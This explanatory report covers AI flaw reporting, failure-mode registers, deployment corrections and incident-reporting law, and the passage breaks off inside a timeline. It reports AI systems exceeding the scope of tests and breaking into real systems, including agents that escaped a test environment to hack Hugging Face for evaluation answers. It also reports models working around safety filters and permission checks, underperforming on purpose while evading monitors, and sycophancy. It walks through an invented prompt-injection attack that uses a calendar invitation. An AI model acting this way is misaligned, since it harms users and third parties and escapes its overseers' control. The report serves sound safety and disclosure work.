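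In the second step, the reporter identifies the affected system. Later questions cover the flaw's effects, the evidence, how to reproduce the flaw and whether the reporter plans to publish. The reporter rates the severity for individuals and for society separately, because a model that flatters people may do little harm to each person but a lot across millions. In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. The software uses the answers to suggest recipients, such as the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, or an incident database if harm has already happened.

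FLARE-AI is only partly in use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it as a working demo on 1 July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Anyone could create and download a report, but the system delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. It connects to CERT/CC's platform, among other routes. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage.

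FLARE-AI's designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It should save researchers time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But a bad report sent to a dozen companies with a few clicks can waste the time of every triage team that receives it. FLARE-AI will need good ways to filter out duplicates and unsupported claims, especially now that AI can write both.

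### Publishing flaws that nobody can fully repair

Keeping a software vulnerability secret for a few months makes sense because it gives the company time to write a patch, but a flaw in an AI model may have no patch. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at other tasks, or may not be feasible. Companies may therefore keep running systems that they know are vulnerable.

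Companies and researchers disagree about how often this is the case. OpenAI has argued that model safety problems cannot be fixed directly in the way bounty programmes assume, and Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a filter can block the known versions of an attack while the underlying weakness remains.

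If a flaw can't be fully repaired, keeping it secret protects people only until someone else finds it, which may not take long. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. With so many available, hiding one would achieve little. Secrecy also prevents deployers from protecting themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

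Publishing a working attack gives it to people who could never have found it themselves. Even a temporary delay can be valuable if the attack helps someone build a weapon. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret flaw independently. The chance that they have found it is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. A short delay would probably protect people while the provider adds partial defences, but keeping the flaw secret indefinitely would mostly keep deployers from knowing about it.

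Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, tells developers in advance about security vulnerabilities that could soon cause concrete harm and have a feasible technical fix. The policy includes universal jailbreaks in this group but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. This is sensible for flaws like bias, where keeping the problem secret at first protects hardly anyone. It is less helpful for a dangerous flaw with no feasible fix, because such a flaw doesn't meet the policy's definition of a security vulnerability.

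For those flaws, it helps to separate a general warning from the details needed to exploit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, while the full prompts and harmful outputs stay confidential. The set period matters most when the company hasn't fixed the flaw, since it could otherwise postpone publication forever. Attackers can still learn where to look from a general warning, so the period should be longer when the flaw is dangerous and deployers can do nothing about it.

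### One report, three providers

In this invented example, Dana Okafor, an independent researcher, discovers that a stranger can send Alder a meeting invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asks Alder to answer the invitation, it sometimes includes the titles of the user's private meetings in its reply. The attack works in 14 of Okafor's 20 attempts. It also works 9 times out of 20 on Birch and twice on Cedar, two assistants from other providers.

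| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Okafor reports the flaw to Alder's provider and a central coordinator, with the invitation, the version numbers and the results of all 60 attempts. Nobody has suffered harm yet, but someone could exploit the flaw, so it counts as a vulnerability. |
| 1 | Alder's provider acknowledges the report and promises an assessment within three days. |
| 3 | Its staff reproduce the attack in 33 of 50 attempts and rate it as severe, because anyone who knows a user's address can try it. |
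| 4 | The coordinator alerts the providers of Birch and Cedar and proposes to publish on day 90. |
| 6 | Cedar's provider tries the attack five times, sees nothing wrong and closes the report. |
| 9 | At the coordinator's request, it tries 50 more times. The attack works six times, and it reopens the report. |
| 12 | Alder's provider makes the assistant ask for approval before it replies to strangers. |
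| 40 | Birch's provider adds a filter that cuts the attack's success rate from 45% to 3%. |
| 55 | Cedar's provider releases a corrected version, but it had published the old model's weights and can't change the copies that people downloaded. |
| 90 | The coordinator publishes the affected versions, the available defences and Okafor's name, but not the hidden instructions. |

The mistake on day 6 is easy to make. If the attack works on Cedar 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five attempts will all fail, compared with about 0.5% for 50 attempts. Because Okafor recorded every attempt, the coordinator had a reason to ask for more.

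By day 90 only Alder has a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, and it fails if users approve replies without reading them. The published notice is most useful to companies still running old copies of Cedar, because they can stop it from answering invitations until they install the new version. These companies might never have heard of the problem if Okafor had reported it only to Alder's provider, under a bounty agreement that barred her from telling anyone else.

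## Recording known failure modes

Companies with old copies of Cedar could protect themselves because somebody had recorded which versions had the flaw and which defences worked. A provider needs the same information about every failure it knows of, whether a tester, a filter or an outsider found it. It can keep this in a failure-mode register, a maintained list of known failure modes with each one's evidence, severity, status and owner. Without a register, staff may treat a recurring failure as new, and a later team may remove a safeguard because nobody remembers why it exists.

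### A complete entry

This entry covers the calendar failure from Alder's monitoring plan. Alder 4 doubled the rate of disclosures, and Alder 4.1 is the corrected version. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | When a user books a meeting about a sensitive staff matter, Alder sometimes writes the private reason in the title |
| Conditions | People outside the meeting can read the calendar; much more likely if the user asks for a "clear" title |
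| Versions and products | Confirmed in Alder 3, 4 and 4.1; phone app not yet tested |
| Frequency | Alder 4: 13 in 6,000 sensitive entries, or 2.2 per 1,000 (95% interval 1.2–3.7). Alder 4.1: 3 in 8,000, or 0.4 per 1,000 (0.1–1.1) |
| Severity | Serious: colleagues learn about one person's health or job, and nobody can make them forget it |
| Evidence | 16 transcripts with names removed, two complaints, results of the return test |
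| Safeguards | Retraining in Alder 4.1; deployers can switch to neutral titles |
| Status | Reduced, but not confirmed to be below the limit of 1 per 1,000 |
| Owner | Ines Moreau; Tomas Lind must approve a change of status |
| Return test | 500 requests for a "clear" title in a simulated company; three or more disclosures raise an alarm |
| Last check | 30 November 2026, on Alder 4.1 |

The description covers only what Alder does. "Alder doesn't understand privacy" would be a theory about the cause, and if the theory were wrong, staff might not recognise the failure when it came back. The conditions should be specific enough for a stranger to reproduce the failure.

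The frequency field should give the counts as well as the rate, because a rate from a small sample can be far from the true rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The entry should also describe the conditions the rate was measured under. These runs were hacking exercises with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so 21% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

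"Last check" should include what staff searched as well as when. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no others of similar severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage. An entry that recorded only "checked in July" would not have shown that the first search was incomplete.

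### When two failures are the same

An entry that is too broad, such as "Alder reveals private information", can never be closed. The provider could stop Alder from revealing meeting titles, and the entry would still be open because of emails. Entries that are too narrow are no better, because fifty complaints recorded separately look like fifty unrelated oddities.

The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has a useful rule for counting flaws. It lists two flaws separately if developers can fix them independently. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two web browsers that contain the same kind of error. The errors get separate numbers because fixing one browser doesn't fix the other. If it is unclear whether the fixes are independent, the rules suggest a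 single number, because splitting an entry is easier than merging two.

The rule is harder to apply to a trained model. One round of retraining can change many behaviours, and the provider may not know which ones belong in the same entry until it tries a repair. The provider can start with one entry and attach a separate record of each failure. Suppose the entry for Alder also covers private details that Alder posts in team channels. If retraining reduces the disclosures in titles but not those in channels, the provider can split the entry and assign each record to the right one.

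This choice matters for the Claude incidents. In the four that Anthropic found, an evaluation partner's misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, although the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. In AISI's test, the testers had deliberately allowed this access. Correcting the partner's configuration would have prevented the four incidents but not AISI's, so the two test set-ups need separate entries. The model might have avoided both kinds of incident by checking whether its targets were real before acting. It would therefore make sense to link both entries to a third about the model's behaviour, with a different owner.

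### Rating severity when frequency is unknown

Severity is how bad one occurrence of a failure would be, and frequency is how often the failure happens. Some methods combine them in one score. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed from US military procedures of the late 1940s, a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail. The team then scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the three scores.

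To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Alder team scores two failures this way. Sending a payroll file to a stranger scores 9 × 2 × 4 = 72, and misspelling names in invitations scores 3 × 8 × 4 = 96, so the misspelling ranks first. The team knows least about likelihood, yet changing it from 2 to 3 for the payroll failure would raise that score to 108 and reverse the order.

The usual severity score in software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), is based on the reasonable worst case and leaves out frequency. Spring and colleagues applied it to a weakness of models trained by gradient descent, the standard method. Attackers can craft inputs that such models misclassify. Because these models can steer cars, the worst case includes a crash, and the weakness scored 10.0, the maximum. They thought this score was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was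 the wrong tool. They expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0, which would give staff little help in deciding what to fix first.

A better approach is to rate severity for the product people use and record frequency in a separate field, as "unknown" if necessary. The entry's urgency can then be based on the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence. Suppose one user reports that Alder sent a payroll file to a stranger, and staff can't reproduce it in 300 attempts. With no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence, which is 1% here. If users ask Alder to send such files 50,000 times a week, up to about 500 could be misdirected each week. The entry should stay urgent until staff have better evidence, and it should include a deadline for getting that evidence.

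### When to write "fixed"

Spring and colleagues explain that in software security, a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation makes the flaw less harmful but leaves it in place. A programmer can identify the code that was removed, but retraining a model usually changes a huge number of weights slightly, so the only evidence of a repair is that the failure has become rarer.

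The register therefore needs more statuses than "open" and "fixed":

- **Open:** nobody has reduced the failure.
- **Mitigated:** something outside the model, such as a filter, limits the harm.
- **Reduced:** the model fails less often, and the entry gives the new rate.
- **Not observed:** the failure did not occur in a stated number of relevant attempts.
- **Fixed:** the provider has removed the cause.

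Alder's provider could accurately record the failure as "fixed" if it removed the assistant's ability to write titles, but retraining justifies only "reduced". After the correction, reviewers found 3 disclosures in 8,000 entries. That is below the limit of 1 per 1,000, but the upper end of the uncertainty interval is 1.1 per 1,000. If the next 8,000 entries also contain three disclosures, the upper end will fall to 0.8 and the provider can say that the rate is within the limit. At 3 disclosures per 8,000 entries, there would still be seven or eight disclosures in the 20,000 sensitive entries each week.

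Retraining can also teach a model to pass the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI partly guards against this when it tests whether old jailbreaks still work. The test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a fixed set of prompts from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data. If Astra had resisted only the other half, OpenAI would have known that the training hadn't generalised.

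Alder's return test could work the same way, with 250 requests that have caused disclosures before and 250 new ones written by people who haven't seen the correction. Suppose Alder 4 fails 31 of the 500 and Alder 4.1 fails one, a rate of 0.2%. Three or more disclosures in a later run would raise the alarm. If the failure rate rises to 1.2%, the test has a 94% chance of raising it. If the rate stays at 0.2%, about 8% of runs would still raise it by chance, so staff should repeat the test before they call the failure a regression.

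### Passing entries to the next version

A new version should start with every entry in the register, including the closed ones, each marked "untested". The failure frequencies already recorded apply only to the old version. The new version may have inherited old failures, as GPT-3 did, or lost an earlier fix because it was trained on different data.

The provider then runs each return test on both versions rather than comparing the new result with an old one on file, because the test may have changed. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, since its policies, datasets and graders change. Its figures for an older model may also come from a later version of that model than the one it tested at launch. If the provider can no longer run the old version, it can at least apply the new grader to the old version's stored answers.

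Developers tend to drop tests once every model passes them. OpenAI dropped two sets of prompt injection tests for this reason. These tests can't help rank models, but they can still reveal a failure that has come back. Alder's provider could keep a small sample of each old test and run it before every release.

If a failure is worse in the new version, the provider also has to decide what to do. It might delay the release, add a safeguard or accept the change because the version is better in other ways. The entry should include the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it.

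### What to publish and what to hold back

A public version of the register can include each entry's description, general conditions, affected versions, frequency, safeguards, status and last check. Deployers need this information to decide whether to switch off a feature. The provider has good reason to withhold personal data and the exact wording of attacks that still work. It should also withhold the return tests, because a future model could learn the answers in training and pass them from memory.

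Providers may also have worse reasons for secrecy. Pratt and Tanjaya found that trade secrets and fear of legal or market scrutiny were among the obstacles to publishing information about a model's effects. A provider can cite security when its real reason is one of these. It can make this harder to do by publishing a one-line notice for every entry it withholds, with a date on which somebody outside the product team will review the decision. An attacker has nothing to exploit in the calendar failure, so only the transcripts and the test need to stay private. Deployers would benefit from knowing that the word "clear" makes a disclosure more likely.

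### What existing records leave out

Several kinds of record already cover part of this. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that report a model's intended uses and its test results, including results for different groups of people. System cards grew out of them and are much longer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, as an open-source database to which people can submit risks.

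| Record | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose and test results | Failures that people find later; status and owner |
| System card | A model and its safeguards at release | A numbered list of failures that carries over to the next model |
| AI Incident Database | Single events with alleged harm or near harm | Flaws that have caused no event yet; exposure |
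| AVID | Flaws and risks that people submit | Whatever nobody submits; the provider's own measurements |
| CVE | Vulnerabilities in identifiable products | Bias and other problems outside security; how often a failure happens |
| FMEA | Ways in which parts of a system could fail | Failures that the team didn't imagine |

FMEA is closest to a register in form because it has fields for causes, effects and existing safeguards. But engineers usually write it before a product is in use, and it works best when each part has a known function. Nobody can list a language model's parts and their functions like this. A provider can still use FMEA for the software around the model, such as Alder's connection to the calendar.

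Two entries in the AI Incident Database show the difference between an event and a failure mode. In numbers 541 and 623, both cited by McGregor and colleagues, lawyers submitted court briefs that cited cases a language model had invented. The database rightly counts two incidents, but a register of failure modes would have one entry, "invents legal sources", with both incidents attached as evidence. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such harms are the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem. The two incidents don't show which, because nobody knows how many other lawyers used the same models and got accurate citations.

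### Causes and harms

Databases sort their entries with taxonomies, which Sidhu and colleagues divide into two families. The first classifies why a failure happened. For example, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". The second classifies the resulting harm. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for instance, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one taxonomy of each kind. Its causal taxonomy covers who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional and when it arose, while its domain taxonomy divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

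A register needs to classify failures by both cause and harm, because the same harm can have different causes and the same cause can lead to different harms. Alder may reveal a private meeting because it doesn't account for who can read the title, or because a stranger has hidden instructions in an invitation. Both are breaches of privacy, but the first calls for retraining and the second for a limit on what strangers can make Alder do. The habit that exposes Quinn's improvement plan could also expose the price of a planned takeover, which is a financial harm. Engineers choosing a repair will mostly search the register by cause, while the safety officer deciding what is urgent will mostly search it by harm.

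The label for the cause is more likely to be wrong or to go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so its labels can't show how common each cause is.

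### Why CVE numbers fit trained models badly

A CVE number normally identifies a vulnerability in particular versions of a product. A scanner can detect which version of a web server a company runs, look up the matching numbers and list the necessary updates. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a model on a provider's servers often can't see its version, and that they can't reproduce a problem after the provider has repaired it.

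The CVE system also assumes that a vulnerability is either present or absent, and that somebody can remove it. A model may fail in 2% of attempts before a repair and 0.1% after it, and no rule specifies when its CVE number should be closed. Many organisations require their staff to fix vulnerabilities with CVE numbers promptly, which is impossible if nobody knows how. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every product that used one would have had an open CVE number. They saw some value in such a warning, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose between products.

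Some flaws in AI systems do qualify for CVE numbers. Ordinary programming errors in TensorFlow, a software library for building models, have them. Apple's Face ID received one in 2019 for a vulnerability that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center, considered giving a number to the general weakness of gradient descent and found that the rules seemed to require it. Several of them and their fellow analysts thought the weakness belonged in a catalogue of weakness types instead, and Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

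A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by giving each failure mode its own number in the register and using CVE numbers only for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. If several providers record the same failure, their entries can refer to one another.

### Known failures in recent system cards

System cards are the closest public equivalent to a register. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic published a card for Mythos 5.2 in November, and cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses some of its figures.

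| Model | Known failure or weakness | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Follows instructions hidden in outside material | Resisted 99.79% of test attacks, up from 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Can underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, when testers push it to evade them | None in the card's overview |
| Mythos 5.1 | Works around safety filters or broken permission checks | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions |
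| Mythos 5.1 | Goes along with instructions to state falsehoods that it judges to be fairly harmless | "More often" than recent models, in the summary |
| Mythos 5.2 | Treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a choice | 43% of audit transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1 |

These figures are hard to compare because they have different denominators. OpenAI's 99.79% comes from deliberate attacks. If real attacks succeeded at the same rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about twice. Anthropic's 0.01% comes from the company's own use of the model, where most requests probably gave it no permission check to work around. That figure is also an upper limit, not a count, so 10 million completions could include up to 1,000 cases.

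The 43% figure is the share of test transcripts in which a reviewer with tools for examining the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A register would have the same gap if it recorded how often something happens but not its effect.

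Providers revise their cards after release. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three days in September. It corrected results on a medical benchmark after finding a misconfigured test, explained the limits of its alignment tests more fully and added appendices about other models and products. Anthropic first corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after release, fixing errors including wrong figure labels and a wrong test setting. It changed its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 on at least three days in February, once to lower a benchmark score by 0.1 percentage points. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a single entry, about a token limit. The release-day edition of the Fable 5.1 card has no change log.

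Most of these changes correct or clarify the document. None of the entries in OpenAI's log adds a failure that users found after release. Anthropic reported the four cybersecurity incidents in separate posts. One incident happened in January 2026 with an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August, so a customer relying on the February card wouldn't know about it. Later failures can still affect the next card. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents. But customers still have to combine several documents to learn which failures affect which model.

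### How much providers disclose

The broadest comparison of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model). Its third edition came out in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average in the previous edition was 58 (foxxelabs, *Stanford AI Index 2026*, 2026).

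Companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, since the index team made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. The method may also favour companies that cooperate. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The models the index covered, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now several generations old.

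A high score would not show that a company keeps a good register, because the index covers many other subjects. Pratt and Tanjaya, who looked more directly at what companies publish after release, found that companies with hosted models monitor for policy breaches, but found little evidence that they share summaries of the results. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a follow-up on 13 organisations, describes progress as uneven and notes that providers increasingly share information privately. Private disclosure can help a regulator, but it does not help a deployer who needs to know today whether Alder's meeting titles are safe to switch on.

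## Responding to failures and reporting them to authorities

When a provider finds a serious failure, its staff may have to limit the harm before they understand the cause, and notify an authority before they finish investigating. They need to agree on the order of steps in advance, because people under pressure tend to start with the repair, and a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

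### The order of work

Alder's register includes an unexplained report that the assistant sent a payroll file to a stranger. If a second company reported the same failure, the provider might respond as follows (all details are invented).

| Step | What Alder's provider does |
|---|---|
| Confirm | Copies the second company's set-up, including an address book with two people called Sam Reed. Alder picks the wrong one in 4 of 200 attempts |
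| Preserve evidence | Stops the automatic deletion of logs and saves the failed requests, the model version, its instructions and its permissions |
| Limit harm | Makes Alder show the full address and ask for approval before it sends a file outside the company |
| Notify | Tells the two companies, then other deployers and any authority that the law specifies |
| Find the cause | Discovers that Alder chooses the most recent contact when two names match |
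| Repair | Makes Alder ask which person the user means |
| Check the repair | Repeats the failed requests and tries new ones with other duplicate names |
| Update the records | Changes the register entry, adds a return test and revises the monitoring plan |

The order of some steps can change. If a restriction causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, staff should apply it before confirming the failure. The highest rate consistent with the earlier tests was 500 misdirected files a week, or about 143 in the two days that confirmation might take. Even with a 10% chance that the failure is real and that common, waiting would lead to about 14 misdirected files on average. Asking for approval would add a few seconds to each of about 14,300 requests over the same two days, which seems reasonable. Switching Alder off for two days because of two unexplained reports would be much harder to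 justify.

Providers should preserve evidence of a failure before changing the model. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If staff save an exact copy of the faulty version, they can restrict the live one and still study the failure.

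Deployers need to hear about a failure early because they can do things the provider can't, such as asking a stranger who was sent a leaked payroll file to delete it. They may also have their own legal deadlines. Under EU data protection law, the company whose payroll leaked may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, even if no AI law applies.

Staff often check a repair too briefly. If a system failed 4 times in 200 attempts before the repair, 200 attempts without a failure afterward would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, staff would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The approval step should stay in place until then.

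### From a filter change to withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, adapts incident response from cybersecurity and other industries. It describes the range of restrictions, or deployment corrections, that a provider can impose when a released model turns out to be dangerous. This table draws on the paper's list and runs roughly from mildest to most severe, with invented examples for Alder.

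| Correction | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change a filter or an instruction | Block attachments that look like payroll files | Misses some cases and blocks harmless ones |
| Restrict certain users | Suspend accounts that send spam through Alder | People can open new accounts |
| Limit the amount of use | Allow each user 50 outside emails a day | Slows the harm without stopping it |
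| Remove a capability | Stop Alder from attaching files | Deployers lose a function they rely on |
| Prohibit a use | Ban payroll work | Hard to enforce if deployers hold the logs |
| Return to an earlier version | Replace Alder 5 with Alder 4.1 | Brings back old flaws and may not remove the new one |
| Withdraw the model | Switch Alder off | Every user loses it, including those the flaw never affected |

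These options exist only while the provider controls access, which Cedar's provider lost when it published its model's weights.

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as other organisations come to depend on it. A deployer may have adjusted its software to the model's behaviour, dismissed the staff who used to do the work, or promised its own customers a service that needs the model. Individual users can depend on a model too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. A provider therefore has a stronger commercial reason to hesitate before withdrawing a popular model, even though a flaw in that model could affect more people.

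Providers can avoid some of these problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers keep control over access, build a team to prepare corrections, and agree with downstream users that they may make them. A provider can also keep an earlier version ready to run and practise switching to it. Releasing an update gradually limits how many people a fault affects. If Alder's next version first handles only 1% of the 20,000 sensitive calendar entries a week, a serious fault affects 200 entries instead of 20,000. However, a rare failure would then take about 100 times as long to appear, so a first week without problems would be little evidence that the version has no rare failures.

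### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

Before launch, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Given the good results, the company launched the update despite the testers' unease.

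The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.

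OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the previous version was still available and the failure was conspicuous. It is more troubling that the trial missed the failure. OpenAI believed that a training signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that normally kept flattery in check. The trial then measured whether users liked the result. People often enjoy being flattered, so the failure may have improved the figures that OpenAI used to approve the update.

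OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the test results are good. It also planned to test for flattery, let users opt in to a trial phase to give feedback, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. The promise to block launches matters most, because a tester's unease may be the only early sign of a failure that nobody can yet measure.

### Who must report what, and how fast

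Few failures like this one have to be reported to an authority. The laws focus on severe harm, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply in April 2025. The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Present force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applies, with little effect until the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 |
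| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrections | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with such models | Serious incidents | As under Article 55 | First report in 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 |
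| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | From 1 January 2027 |

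A company that develops a general-purpose model and sells a recruitment product built on it can have duties under two articles of the AI Act. Article 55 covers the model, and Article 73 will cover the product. The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

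The American definition is narrower. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which match those in California's law:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
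3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a smaller provider may have no duty.

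Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days.

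When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. New York's 72 hours run from "determining that an incident occurred", according to Greek News USA's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. In California, the deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, although a State Assembly committee analysis summarised it as 15 days from the incident itself.

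Suppose a provider gets an alert on day 0, has strong evidence on day 2 and is certain on day 20. In Illinois, the report is due on day 5. In New York, the provider could argue that it has until day 23. In California, the report is due on day 17 if strong evidence counts as discovery, or day 35 if only certainty does. A cautious provider will use the earliest date and correct the report later, which both California and Illinois allow.

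The first report can be short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. The reporting systems in California and New York must also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack's text and IRMI, an insurance research organisation. California's portal is already running, and both developers and members of the public can use it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and, under the senate's text, in 2029 in Illinois.

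### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The first major test of these definitions was an internal evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the dates.

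| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
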